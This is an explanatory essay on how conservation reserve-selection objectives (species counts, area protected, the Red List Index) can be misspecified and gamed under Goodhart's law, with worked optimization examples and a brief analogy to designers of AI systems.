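# Misspecified objectives in conservation planning and their lessons for capable optimizers

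## How reserve selection became an optimization problem

Conservation planning means deciding which areas of land and sea to protect, and how, so that the species and habitats of a region survive. Money and land are too limited to protect every worthwhile site. Since the 1980s, many planners have therefore treated the choice as a mathematical optimization problem. They write a formula that scores any possible set of reserves, and a computer searches for the set with the best score. The formula is the *objective*, and whatever does the searching is the *optimizer*. The objective turned out to be the hard part because biodiversity, the variety of living things from genes to ecosystems, is not a single quantity. When planners used a quantity such as the number of species or hectares in its place, they often got plans that scored well but protected little biodiversity. Designers of AI systems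 face a similar task when they train a system on a written objective, so the conservation record is relevant to their work.

### Reserves before optimization

People have set land aside for centuries, for example as sacred groves and royal hunting forests. Modern governments created many of their reserves for scenery or recreation, or because land became available that nobody else wanted. A reserve usually stops or slows farming, logging and mining, and those who stand to lose resist it, so reserves were concentrated on land too steep, dry or remote to earn much. Open Education Alberta's *Systematic Conservation Planning*, a textbook chapter, describes the result as a paradox in which protected areas are easiest to establish where they are least needed. Reserves protected rugged and infertile habitats many times over, but hardly any of the habitats found on good farmland. *The principle of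 complementarity in the design of reserve networks* (Justus and Sarkar, 2002) recounts a 1990 study of the South African Cape, where less than 27% of the reserved land in the study district lay in the area rich in plants of the protea family that grow nowhere else.

Justus and Sarkar date the break with intuition to 1971, when the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe published nine explicit criteria for comparing sites. In 1977 he added a tenth and graded 984 British sites by the criteria, which included size, diversity, naturalness, rarity and fragility. Other ecologists soon produced their own schemes, most of which rewarded richness (the number of species or habitats at a site) or rarity. A typical scheme scored each site on each criterion, added or multiplied the scores, and ranked the sites by the result.

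Scoring of this kind was an advance because it was open and repeatable, but it had a flaw that took some years to emerge. Robert Pressey, an Australian planner who had scored coastal wetlands before joining the New South Wales parks service in 1986, described the flaw in a 2012 interview, Current Conservation's *Systematic Conservation Planning*. The sites at the top of the list tend to contain the same things. An agency that buys from the top down keeps paying for the same rich community and runs out of money before it reaches the sites near the bottom, including those of species that live among few others.

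### From Tasmania to a general method

Jamie Kirkpatrick encountered this flaw around 1980 on the central east coast of Tasmania. He had records of 24 poorly protected plant species in grid cells of one square kilometre, and he first tried a ranked list. To include every species, he would have had to go so far down the list that, according to Pressey, the people whose land he needed would never have accepted the plan.

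So Kirkpatrick changed the procedure. For each species that grew mostly within the study area, a cell earned 100 points if no reserve contained the species and 50 if reserves contained a little of it. For species more common outside the study area, the points were 25 and 10. He treated the cell with the highest total as a reserve, lowered the points for the species in it, rescored every remaining cell, and again chose the highest. He stopped when the best remaining cell scored less than 30. The method, which he published in 1983, selected seven areas. Pressey recalls that Kirkpatrick did the work with pencil and paper, and that all seven areas became reserves after some boundary adjustments, largely through Kirkpatrick's persistence.

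Even in this small exercise, the stopping rule, a cut-off score, involved a value judgement about what to save. A cell whose only claim to selection was one species that no reserve contained, but that was more common elsewhere, scored 25. This was below the cut-off, so the cell was left out. That may well have been the right decision, since planners elsewhere could look after the species.

Others reached the same idea without knowing of Kirkpatrick's work; Justus and Sarkar count at least four independent discoveries. In 1984 Phillip Ackery and Richard Vane-Wright worked through the milkweed butterflies of the Indo-Pacific by hand. Four territories (Sulawesi, Biak, Mindanao and New Guinea) covered 69 of the region's 125 species. Fourteen more territories brought the total to 115, and the last ten species required another five. In 1988 Chris Margules, Nick Nicholls and Pressey wrote the first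 complete algorithm, for wetlands on an Australian floodplain. It first selected every wetland that had a species found in no other. Then it found the rarest species not yet covered and, from the wetlands where that species grew, selected the one that added the most uncovered species. It repeated this step until every species was covered.

To include each of 98 native plants at least once, the algorithm needed 20 wetlands, or 44.9% of the total wetland area. When it also had to include each of nine wetland types, it needed 29 wetlands and 75.3% of the area. One or a few well-chosen reserves would therefore not have been enough to protect this floodplain's biodiversity, although many people had assumed that they would be enough for a region.

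In 1991 Vane-Wright and colleagues named the shared idea *complementarity*, meaning what a site adds to the sites already selected. A site with two species adds more than a site with forty if the plan already includes all forty but neither of the two. A site's value can therefore change each time planners select another one, so no fixed ranking can express it.

Margules and Pressey drew the work together in 2000 in the journal *Nature*, under the title "Systematic conservation planning". Their framework has six stages, and planners still start from it. Giakoumi, Richardson and colleagues, in *Advances in systematic conservation planning to meet global biodiversity goals*, restated the stages in 2025 much as follows:

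1. Gather and map data on the region's biodiversity.
2. Set conservation goals, with numbers wherever possible.
3. Measure how far existing reserves already meet those goals.
4. Select additional areas to make up the shortfall.
5. Carry out conservation on the ground.
6. Maintain and monitor the reserves, and revise the management.

Planners can return to earlier stages. If a selected site proves to be degraded, or its owner refuses to sell, they go back to stage 4 and look for a substitute. Later versions of the framework added separate steps for consulting the people a plan affects and for collecting data on how they use the land.

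Three terms from this framework recur in later work. A *planning unit* is one parcel of land or sea that a plan can select. Open Education Alberta lists a grid of squares or hexagons of 1,000 hectares or less as the most common choice, with watersheds and townships as alternatives. A *feature* is anything mapped that a plan is meant to conserve, such as a species or a type of forest. Nobody has mapped most species, so the mapped features also have to serve as *surrogates* for them. A *target* is a minimum amount of a feature, set in advance. Margules and Pressey gave the examples of three occurrences of each species or 1,500 hectares of each vegetation type.

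### The two problems in symbols

The optimization happens in stage 4. Kirkpatrick's procedure and its successors produced good plans, but nobody could tell how far those plans fell short of the best possible one. To find out, planners had to state the problem separately from any procedure for solving it. They borrowed two formulations from facility location, the branch of operations research concerned with where to put things like fire stations. Williams, ReVelle and Levin (2005) set out both in *Spatial attributes and reserve design models*.

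Number the planning units *j* = 1, 2, …, *n* and the features *i* = 1, 2, …, *m*. Then let

- xⱼ equal 1 if the plan selects unit *j*, and 0 if it does not;
- cⱼ be the cost of unit *j*;
- rᵢⱼ be the amount of feature *i* in unit *j*;
- tᵢ be the target for feature *i*.

The *minimum-set problem* is to meet every feature's target at the least cost:

minimize Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ

subject to Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ ≥ tᵢ for every feature *i*, with each xⱼ either 0 or 1.

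The sign Σⱼ means "add up over all planning units". Because xⱼ is 0 for every unit outside the plan, the first line adds up the cost of the selected units only. The second line adds up how much of feature *i* those units contain and requires the total to reach the target. Cost can be measured in something other than money. *Optimizing the conservation of migratory species over their full annual cycle*, for example, uses area, so the best plan is the smallest one that meets all the targets.

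The *maximal-coverage problem* turns this round. It fixes the budget and asks for the most conservation benefit that the budget can buy. In the simplest version the benefit is a count of species. Let rᵢⱼ now be 1 if species *i* lives in unit *j* and 0 if it does not, let B be the budget, and let yᵢ be 1 if the plan includes species *i* at least once and 0 otherwise:

maximize Σᵢ yᵢ

subject to yᵢ ≤ Σⱼ rᵢⱼxⱼ for every species *i*, and Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ ≤ B, with each xⱼ and yᵢ either 0 or 1.

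The first constraint ensures that a species counts as protected only if it lives in at least one of the plan's units, and the second keeps the plan within the budget. Planners often replace the plain count with a benefit function, a curve that gives the value of protecting each amount of a feature.

An invented region of four sites and five species is small enough to solve both problems by hand. A 1 in the table means the species lives at the site.

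| Site | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Species 4 | Species 5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The old method ranks sites by richness, which puts A first and B second. Together they cost 8 but contain only four species, because every species in B is also in A. Species 5 is left unprotected.

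In the minimum-set problem, the plan must include each species in at least one site, at the lowest total cost. Species 1, 2 and 3 live only at A and B, so the plan needs at least one of those sites. Species 5 lives only at C and D, so the plan also needs C or D. That leaves four pairs to check. A with C costs 7 and A with D costs 6, and both pairs include all five species. B with D costs 4 but misses species 4, and adding a third site to include it would bring the cost to at least 6. B with C includes all five species and costs 5, so it is the best plan, even though it leaves out A, the site with the most species. A stepwise method that always takes the site with the most new species would have chosen A first, then D as the cheaper way to add species 5, for a total cost of 6.

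For the maximal-coverage problem, suppose the budget is 4. Site A costs more than that. Sites C and D together cover two species, and B alone covers three. B and D together cost exactly 4 and cover four species, the most this budget allows. This plan leaves out species 4. The objective counts every species as one, so its value would be the same whether species 4 were a common weed or the last population of its kind.

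### Approximate search, successive removal and exact solution

Four sites allow sixteen possible plans, and each additional site doubles the number. A recent global study of the ocean, *Prioritizing reducing impacts on species to minimize residual reserves*, works with 145,894 planning units. No computer can list every possible plan for a problem of that size, and the programs that planners use differ mainly in how they find a plan without listing them all.

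Marxan, for years the standard tool, addresses the minimum-set problem with some added penalty terms. According to *Software for prioritizing conservation actions based on probabilistic information*, it searches for several good solutions by simulated annealing. The program starts from some set of units and repeatedly tries a small random change, such as adding or dropping one unit. It keeps every change that improves the score. Early in the run it also keeps many changes that worsen the score, but it keeps fewer of these as the run goes on. Keeping some of these changes lets the search leave a plan that is better only than its near neighbours. Because each run can end with a different plan, planners run the program a hundred times or more and map how often it selects each unit.

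Zonation works from the opposite end and does not require a target. It begins with the whole landscape selected and removes one grid cell at a time, always the cell whose loss least reduces the total conservation value of what remains. *Threats from urban expansion, agricultural transformation and forest loss* explains that the program keeps its choices balanced by giving a species' remaining cells more weight as other cells containing it are removed. The order of removal ranks the entire landscape, with the last cells left at the top, so a planner who can afford a tenth of the land can select the top tenth.

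The third tool, prioritizr, is a package for the statistical language R. It translates the planner's problem into integer linear programming, the form used for both problems above, and passes it to an exact solver. Such a solver typically starts by allowing a plan to include fractions of a unit. The resulting cost is a lower limit on the cost of any real plan. The solver then fixes units in or out step by step, and discards a group of plans once the lower limit on their cost exceeds the cost of a plan it has already found. The result is the best possible plan or, according to CRAN's *prioritizr* page, one within a gap of the best that the user specifies beforehand.

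Schuster, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing*, compared the two approaches on a case in British Columbia. The exact solvers produced plans 12–30% cheaper than those from simulated annealing, the method Marxan uses. Comparisons with Zonation are harder to interpret. Albuquerque and Beier (2015), in *Rarity-Weighted Richness*, used eleven datasets to test a simple score in which a species counts for more the fewer sites it occupies. Sites ranked by that score represented species more efficiently, on average, than sites ranked by Zonation. But Zonation is designed to keep a balanced share of every feature across the landscape. Counting the species present at least once barely measures that, so which tool did better depends on the objective used to judge them.

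### How an objective fails

Pressey likewise says that the priorities produced by the software he helped write are not absolute, because they depend on the data and objectives that planners supply. If either is wrong, the plan will be wrong too, however well the software searches for a solution.

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the objective as written and what its authors want. It usually enters through a *proxy*, a measure that stands in the objective in place of the end itself. The number of species inside reserves is a proxy for the survival of species. Planners cannot do without proxies, since nobody can enter the survival of every living thing into a computer, and a proxy does no harm as long as whatever raises it also serves the end. The trouble starts when an optimizer can raise one without the other. *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that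 a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. ("Target" here means a number that somebody tries to hit, a looser sense than the planner's minimum amount.)

Conservation objectives fail in three ways that call for different remedies, so it pays to keep them apart.

The minimum-set problem as written above requires a species to be present when the planners draw up the plan, but it has no term for whether the species will still be there later. Williams and colleagues collect three studies that identified a minimum set from old records and then checked the same sites in later records. The sets had lost 36% of their species after 11 years in one study, 16% after 63 years in another, and 6 to 12% after 10 years in the third. Later surveyors may have overlooked some of the missing species, and other sites might have lost as many. Still, losses are what one would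 expect from a formula that doesn't distinguish a large forest from an isolated fragment. The remedy is to rewrite the formula. For instance, *The Generalized Reserve Set Covering Problem with Connectivity and Buffer Requirements* (Álvarez-Miranda, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2019) adds constraints that join the selected sites into connected areas and surround each core with a buffer.

A sound formula can still fail on bad data. Pressey describes a project on the islands of the Great Barrier Reef in which the team built a table of islands and species and found it full of false absences. For example, everything known about lizards came from intensive study of three islands. An optimizer using this table would treat those three islands as the only places to protect lizards, and rewording the objective would not correct the error. The team dropped most species and kept a few groups it had reliable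 data for, such as nesting turtles and seabirds.

In the third case, people change their behaviour because somebody judges them by the number. Suppose a government pays a parks agency for each species it lists in its reserves. The list may have been a fair guide to the agency's work before, but now the agency gains by counting doubtful sightings, surveying its own reserves more thoroughly than the land outside, and buying a cheap site with one new species instead of an expensive site that needs protection from ploughing. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Better surveys and extra terms in the formula help only partly, because the agency can adapt to them too. Somebody has to change what the agency is paid for or who counts the species.

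A better solver fixes none of these three problems. Schuster and colleagues measured savings on the objective as written, with the data as given. An exact solution can even remove protection that nobody thought to specify. In the invented region, the plan based on ranking sites by richness bought both A and B, so it protected species 1, 2 and 3 twice, while the optimal plan, B with C, protects each of those species at only one site. Under the formula, the second copy adds cost but no benefit. Williams and colleagues list redundancy among the factors that help species persist, and if a fire destroys species 2 at site B, the richness-based plan still has it at A but the optimal plan has lost it. Planners who want that insurance can raise the target to two sites for each species. They would then have to buy all four sites, at a cost of 11 instead of 5, and no solver can determine whether the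 insurance is worth the extra 6.

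## Stating the end before choosing the measure

Whether a second site for every species is worth an extra 6 depends on what the plan is for. The second site is a waste of money if the purpose is to have each species on a list of protected species, but it may be well worth buying if the plan is meant to keep them all alive in fifty years. Planners therefore need to say what they want before they decide what to count, but many start from whatever is easy to count, such as money, hectares or species.

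### From money spent to difference made

*From displacement activities to evidence-informed decisions in conservation* (Pressey, Weeks and Gurney, 2017) sorts conservation measures by how far they are from the purpose of conservation. *Inputs* are the staff, time and money that go into a programme. *Outputs* are its countable products, such as square kilometres of reserve or numbers of pest animals culled. *Outcomes* are the effects of those products: how much of each feature lies inside reserves (representation), how severe the threats are, and how the species and habitats are faring. *Impact* is the outcome with protection minus the outcome that would have occurred without it (the *counterfactual*).

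Suppose, to take an invented case, that an agency builds a fence to save a small marsupial from foxes. It could report any of these figures:

| Measure | What the agency reports | How a good figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 million dollars spent | The money paid for a fence in the wrong place |
| Output | 40 km of fence built | Few of the marsupials live behind it |
| Representation | 5% of the species' range fenced | Foxes still live inside the fence |
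| Threat outcome | 80% fewer foxes inside | Cats now eat the young that foxes used to eat |
| Biodiversity outcome | Twice as many marsupials inside | Good rains doubled their numbers outside too |
| Impact | The increase beyond what would have happened without the fence | The estimate of what would have happened is wrong |

These links also fail in real programmes. Standard ratings of how well staff manage a reserve rely heavily on inputs, and Pressey and co-authors cite a 2015 review that found only three studies comparing such ratings with impact, none of which found a relationship. A later study of marine reserves did link management resources to ecological results, though its sample was small.

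Representation matters most here because both problems in the previous section reward it. *Why does conservation minimize opportunity costs?*, by Smallhorn-West and Pressey, describes the 2004 rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which placed at least 20% of every bioregion (a broad type of marine environment) in zones closed to fishing. Highly protected zones grew from under 5% of the park to a third of it, but the extent of existing trawling shrank by less than 5%. On the soft seabed where trawlers work, the closed zones covered the areas least valuable to them. Smallhorn-West and Pressey cite *The mismeasure of conservation* (Pressey and other co-authors, 2021) for the general point that a plan can meet its representation targets and still miss the purpose of conservation.

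Agencies understandably report outputs, because they can safely promise them in return for funding. A contractor can guarantee 40 km of fence, but nobody can guarantee that a species will recover. Some major funding programmes also report their inputs, outputs and activities but not their impact. Pressey and colleagues question this practice and suggest that, before adopting any measure, planners ask whether it could send money to the wrong places and whether it could make progress look better than it is.

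### The arithmetic of impact

A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A planner with a budget of 5 can buy either five remote areas for 1 each or one area on the farming frontier for 5. Every area covers 1,000 km². Over the plan's duration, each remote area would lose 2% of its habitat without protection and 1% with it, compared with 40% and 10% for the frontier area.

With xⱼ again marking which planning units the plan selects, let aⱼ be the area of unit *j*, uⱼ the share of its habitat that would disappear without protection, and vⱼ the share that would disappear with it. Then

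impact = Σⱼ aⱼ(uⱼ − vⱼ)xⱼ.

The remote plan avoids 5 × 1,000 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 50 km² of loss. The frontier plan avoids 1,000 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 300 km².

| | Five remote areas | One frontier area |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 5 |
| Area protected | 5,000 km² | 1,000 km² |
| Habitat left in the reserves at the end | 99% | 90% |
| Loss avoided | 50 km² | 300 km² |

The two plans cost the same, but the frontier plan prevents more clearing. Across all six areas together, clearing would take 500 km² with no plan, 450 km² with the remote plan and 200 km² with the frontier plan. Yet the remote plan protects five times the area, and its reserves would be in better condition. At the end of the period, an inspector would find them almost untouched, but would find 100 km² of cleared land in the frontier reserve.

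The frontier plan stays ahead as long as the frontier area would lose more than 15% of its habitat without protection, so the estimate of 40% could be far too high without changing the choice. The choice is more sensitive to the estimate for the remote areas, because the two plans would tie if those areas would lose 7% without protection instead of 2%. A planner with time to check only one number should therefore check that one, by asking whether roads and farms are likely to reach the remote areas and how many years the plan should cover.

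Square kilometres of habitat are still a proxy. If each remote square kilometre held species that live nowhere else, the planner might reasonably value it more than six on the frontier, and the ranking would reverse.

### The objection that nobody can observe the counterfactual

We can check on a map that a plan protects 5,000 km², but we can't observe that it prevented farmers from clearing 300 km², because that clearing never happened. Critics therefore consider this kind of impact too speculative to serve as an objective.

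Pressey and colleagues accept that the estimates are difficult. The most intuitive method is *matching*, which pairs each protected site with an unprotected one that is similar in features such as slope and distance from markets, and uses the unprotected site to estimate what would have happened without protection. Some protected sites have no good match. Comparing a site with land just across its boundary can mislead, because boundaries often follow a change in slope or soil that made the land outside more likely to be ploughed anyway. Protection may also push clearing elsewhere. In the invented example, the frontier plan would lose its advantage if 250 of the 300 km² of clearing moved to unprotected land nearby.

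They reply that impact, despite these difficulties, is the quantity that reflects the purpose of a reserve, and that estimates will improve as more people work on them. They add that decision-makers already rely on an unstated model of the world. The formula above shows how. If protection avoided the same share of loss everywhere, uⱼ − vⱼ would be a single number *d*, impact would equal *d* times the total area, and ranking plans by area would be exactly right. So a planner who counts hectares is still making an assumption about the counterfactual, namely that it makes no difference where the hectares are. That assumption is usually false, since reserves tend to be in places where little would have been lost anyway. One study they cite estimated that about 91% of the forest in Costa Rica's reserves would have survived 37 years without protection.

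This is a good answer to the charge that impact is too speculative, but an agency judged by avoided loss still gains by forecasting heavy clearing. Goodhart's law applies to impact as much as to hectares, and perhaps more, because an outsider can check a map more easily than a forecast. Somebody other than the agency should make the forecast, or at least set the method in advance. Where data on species are too thin for such a forecast, Pressey and colleagues would have planners aim to avoid threats, which is a proxy but a closer one than area.

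### Asking why an objective matters

Decision analysts have general terms for the difference between hectares and avoided loss. Ralph Keeney, one of the field's founders, separates *fundamental objectives*, the reasons for caring about a decision, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help achieve something else. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he complains that people usually list their options before asking how to judge them. He gives the example of air pollution standards, whose designers have usually concentrated on parts per million of each pollutant, although the people affected also care about their health, how far they can see and whether they will keep their jobs.

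To separate means from ends, a planner can repeatedly ask one question: "Why is that important?" *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) credits this test to a textbook by Clemen and Reilly. A planner told to protect 30% of a region might answer that protection will reduce clearing. Less clearing matters because species need the habitat. The survival of the species matters in itself, at least for this decision, so the questions stop there. Protecting 30% and reducing clearing are means, and survival is the end. Each step from means to end relies on a claim about the world that may be false. In the remote areas, for example, protection hardly reduces clearing.

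People asked why a reef matters will not all stop at the same answer. A fishing village may stop at its catch, and a plan that affects the village then has two fundamental objectives to weigh. A planner who writes the formula alone in an afternoon will probably miss some objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, report that people making important personal decisions often miss up to half of the objectives they later recognise as important.

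*Asset Management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, warns against including a means objective alongside the end, because doing so counts the same thing twice. An oil company that scores a pipeline on both accidents and deaths counts the fatal accidents twice. In conservation the effect can be worse than double counting, because the means can outweigh the end. If the planner with a budget of 5 simply added area protected to loss avoided, the remote plan would score 5,050 and the frontier plan 1,300.

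### Value judgements inside scores

Game, Kareiva and Possingham (2013), in *Six Common Mistakes in Conservation Priority Setting*, describe errors they had often seen in agencies, charities and published work. The most common, in their experience, is trying to solve an ill-defined problem. They ask planners to set out four things before ranking anything: an objective, a list of possible actions, a model of how each action affects the objective, and a limit on resources. Many plans, for example, include the goal to "maintain ecosystem function" without specifying whether this means the function of the selected area or of a wider ecosystem that depends on it. The two readings can lead to different priorities.

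Three of the other mistakes follow from leaving out one of these parts. Some planners call their work an "assessment" to avoid admitting that it allocates money, and then tend to ignore costs. Many rank species or places, although only actions use resources. Game and colleagues suggest checking whether anyone would know what to do in a place that ranked first. Most planners also leave out the chance that an action will fail, or add a feasibility score to the other scores. When scores are added, an action that is certain to fail can still rank high if its promised benefit is large enough. Multiplying the benefit by the probability of success would give that action an expected benefit of zero.

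The remaining two mistakes, arbitrary scores and hidden value judgements, are harder to notice because the result looks rigorous. One widely used scheme, from the charity The Nature Conservancy, rated a habitat's size, condition and surroundings as very good (4), good (3.5), fair (2.5) or poor (1) and averaged the three. A habitat rated fair on all three averages 2.5, while one with two ratings of good and one of poor averages about 2.67 and so ranks higher. If "good" were worth 3 instead of 3.5, the second average would fall to about 2.33 and the order would reverse, even though neither habitat had changed. The ratings record only that good is better than fair, but the average also depends on how much better. Game and colleagues recommend measuring in natural units, such as hectares or numbers of animals, wherever possible.

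Some planners replace the arithmetic with a look-up table that gives an overall rating for each combination. Two of the three authors later worked on a planning process that had used one. In that table, fair size with fair surroundings was rated poor overall, and poor size with very good surroundings was rated good, but very good size with poor surroundings was rated only fair. The planner may have believed that surroundings matter more to wildlife, or that they are easier to fix, or may just have been careless. Readers couldn't tell which from the table, so they couldn't argue with the reasoning.

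Game and colleagues would keep the judgements, but they think donors would be better served by an open admission that a ranking rests on intuition than by a table that disguises it. When The Nature Conservancy was deciding where in Africa to start new projects, Game asked the staff to sketch a curve for each factor, such as habitat fragmentation or quality of government, showing how it affected a country's priority. The team turned the curves into formulas and combined them with costs. The result still depended on what the staff valued, but a colleague who disagreed could identify the curve they disputed and say how its shape should change.

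### The Red List Index as a target

The same questions arise for the indicators that governments use to judge the state of nature. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments and conservation groups, keeps a Red List that places each assessed species in a category of extinction risk. The Red List Index turns the categories into one number. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, give the usual weights: 0 for Least Concern, 1 for Near Threatened, 2 for Vulnerable, 3 for Endangered, 4 for Critically Endangered and 5 for Extinct. If W is the sum of the weights over N species, then

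index = 1 − W / 5N.

The Red List Index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. Its designers count a change of category only if the species' status has really changed, not if researchers have merely learned more about it. They also had to correct their first formula, which calculated each value from the previous one, because once the result fell below zero, further declines in the species made it rise.

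In 2011 the ecologist Adrian Newton asked what Goodhart's law implied for indicators like this one. Klain and Chan (2011), in *Review in Faculty of 1000*, summarised the warning that people tend to manipulate any measure that gains official recognition as an indicator. Under the index's formula, if five of ten species are of Least Concern, two Vulnerable, two Endangered and one Critically Endangered, W is 14 and the index is 0.72. Moving the Critically Endangered species to Endangered raises the index to 0.74, and so does moving a Vulnerable species to Near Threatened. A government that wanted a better index would choose whichever was cheaper, most likely a species already close to a threshold.

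Butchart and colleagues also give an alternative set of weights, based on the chance of extinction in each category: 0.5 for Critically Endangered, 0.05 for Endangered, 0.005 for Vulnerable and 0.0005 for Near Threatened. With these weights, rescuing the Critically Endangered species is worth a hundred times as much as improving a Vulnerable one. Analysts mostly use the equal steps, because under the alternative the index responds to little except movements in and out of the Critically Endangered category. That is a defensible reason to use equal steps in a monitoring tool, which should show change across the whole list, but a poor reason to use them in a formula that allocates money. A government that adopts the index as its objective also adopts the equal steps.

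The index does not register changes within a category. *Protecting Important Sites for Biodiversity Contributes to Meeting Global Conservation Targets* notes that a widespread species of Least Concern may decline by up to 25% without moving the index. An agency that cared only about the index could let common species decline to just above the threshold. This is an inference from the formula, not a record of what any agency has done. Planners can make this sort of check before a measure becomes a target.

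### What the global indicators cover

The Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which governments adopted in 2022, spreads the risk over many indicators. It has four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030, including one to protect 30% of land and sea. Countries must report on 26 numerical "headline" indicators and 14 others that they score from a questionnaire about their laws and policies.

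Affinito, Butchart and colleagues (2025) tested the indicators against the text in *Assessing coverage of the monitoring framework of the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework*. They divided the goals and targets into 190 elements that a country could separately achieve or fail to achieve, and expert reviewers agreed on how well the indicators tracked each one. The required indicators fully cover 36 elements (19%) and partly cover another 76 (40%). If every country also reported every optional indicator and breakdown, full coverage would rise to 55 elements and partial coverage to 90. Even then, 23 elements (12%) would have no indicator.

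Target 12, on green and blue spaces in cities, shows how narrow a required measure can be. Its nine elements include the area, quality and connectedness of these spaces and the native wildlife in them. The headline indicator mainly measures how much public space a city has and who can reach it, so it only partly covers one element. The questionnaire covers another, whether planning rules take biodiversity into account. An optional index of city biodiversity would help with four more, but it needs more data than most cities are likely to have.

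The gaps arose partly because negotiators chose indicators from existing lists while they were still negotiating the goals. The headline indicator for Target 12, for example, came from the UN's earlier Sustainable Development Goals. Keeney criticised the same habit in how people choose options. Reusing indicators had a practical justification, because a poor country can far more easily report a measure that already has data and an organisation to maintain it. The questionnaires are limited in a different way, since they can show that a country has a law, which is roughly an output, but not whether the law has changed anything.

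The indicator for the 30% target measures the total percentage protected. The rest of the target's wording is covered only by optional breakdowns, such as how much of the protected area is important for biodiversity. A country can report the total without them. It can also use its own figures instead of those international bodies calculate for it.

In October 2026, the framework's first global review found that fewer than half of the national targets that countries had assessed were on track (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress*, 2026). The review also found gaps in the data needed to track progress. Governments meeting in Yerevan that month listed monitoring among the areas to strengthen (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026).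 Affinito and colleagues think new required indicators are unlikely before the next global plan in 2030, though governments can add optional ones until then.

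## When the score is the number of species

Species richness is older and simpler than any of these indicators. Kirkpatrick gave up ranked lists around 1980, but richness is still the usual measure of biodiversity. *Beyond Species Richness for Biological Conservation* (Fletcher, Green and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 237 comparisons of how biodiversity responds to environmental change. Of the 237, 80% used richness and 18% used only richness. Fletcher, Green and colleagues also found the term "species richness" in 19,174 policy documents and reports from 1985 to 2023.

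Poor data can spoil any plan, but ranking sites by richness fails even when every record is correct. Suppose a planner can buy two of these three sites:

| Site | Species | Count |
|---|---|---|
| P | a, b, c, d | 4 |
| Q | a, b, c | 3 |
| R | e, f | 2 |

Ranking by count selects P and Q, which have only four species between them. Complementarity selects P and then R, because R adds two species and Q would add none. This second plan covers all six species.

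The ranking optimally solves a different problem. Let sᵢ be the number of selected sites where species *i* lives. Buying the sites with the highest counts maximizes Σᵢ sᵢ, the total number of records, where a record is one species at one site. The planner wanted to maximize Σᵢ min(sᵢ, 1), which counts each species once however many selected sites it occupies. Together, P and Q have seven records but four species, while P and R have six of each.

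British birds show the same difference. Williams, Gibbons and colleagues (1996), in *A comparison of richness hotspots, rarity hotspots, and complementary areas*, selected 5% of Britain's 10 km grid cells in three ways. The richest cells had the most records but only 89% of the country's breeding species. The cells richest in narrowly distributed species had 98%. The complementary set had the fewest records but included every species, at least six times each where possible.

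Complementarity can also take existing reserves into account. The same team started with cells where Sites of Special Scientific Interest, a British form of legal protection, already covered more than half the land. They then searched for the additional cells needed to represent all of Britain's most threatened birds.

### Why widespread species dominate the count

A species adds one to the count of every site where it lives, so widespread species add to more counts than rare ones do. Jetz and Rahbek (2002), in *Geographic range size and determinants of avian species richness*, warned that maps of species richness therefore mainly reflect wide-ranging species and fail to account for narrow-ranging ones, which are often also threatened.

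Kreft, Sommer and Barthlott (2006), in *The significance of geographic range size for spatial diversity patterns*, measured how much each of the 550 palm species native to the Americas influences the richness map, using a grid of 6,638 cells. They scored each species as p(1 − p), where p is the share of cells it occupies. A palm in every cell would score zero, because it would raise every count by one and leave the ranking unchanged. A palm in half the cells would score 0.25, the maximum. The median palm occupies 56 cells and scores about 0.008, one-thirtieth of the maximum. The most widespread fifth of the species accounted for about 80% of the total score.

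Kreft and co-authors also split the palms into four equal groups by range size and compared each group's richness map with the map for all species. The widest-ranging group explained 88% of the variation in total richness, and the other groups explained between 5% and 12% each. A planner who ranked cells by palm richness would thus mostly be ranking them by the widest-ranging quarter of the species, which generally need reserves least.

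Sites whose high counts come from the same widespread species also resemble one another, so buying several of them mostly protects the same species repeatedly. The richest palm cells in the Amazon fit this pattern, whereas those in Central America and on Colombia's Pacific side have a high proportion of narrow-ranging species. The count alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of site, since the richest cell has 78 species in Central America and 69 in the western Amazon. Eastern Brazil is an important centre for palms with medium-sized ranges, but its richest cell has only 29 species and would rank low by species count.

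*Rare species, the coincidence of diversity hotspots and conservation strategies* (1993) tested the assumption that rare species live in the places with the most species. It found that many rare British plants and animals do not occur in the 10 km squares with the most species, and that the richest squares for one group of species were often not the richest for another.

Widespread species often dominate richness patterns, but not always. The measure p(1 − p) gives a species in 1% of cells the same influence as one in 99%, so commonness alone cannot explain the pattern. *Rarity, Commonness, and the Contribution of Individual Species to Species Richness Patterns* (Šizling, Šizlingová and colleagues, 2009) traces it to how richness varies among sites and to most species occupying only a small part of a region. The pattern may differ where those conditions do. A review, *The contribution of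 geographically common and rare species to the spatial distribution* (2023), concludes that widespread species dominate in many studies but not all, partly because researchers judge rarity over areas of different sizes. Crisfield (2019) found that rare plants were more likely to occur in richer sites across a region, but the relationship varied so much among habitat types that richness was still a poor guide to a site's value for rare plants.

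### Six plans for the world's land vertebrates

Veach, Di Minin and colleagues (2017) ran the largest test of what is lost when land is scored by its number of species, in *Species richness as criterion for global conservation area placement*. They took range maps for 21,075 species (6,117 amphibians, 9,724 birds and 5,234 mammals) and divided the world's land into cells about 1.7 km across. They left out Antarctica, cities and the more intensively farmed cropland, and marked down cells where they expected land use to have damaged the habitat by 2040. They then used Zonation to rank the land in six ways and compared the top 17% under each ranking, the share of the world's land that governments had agreed to protect by 2020.

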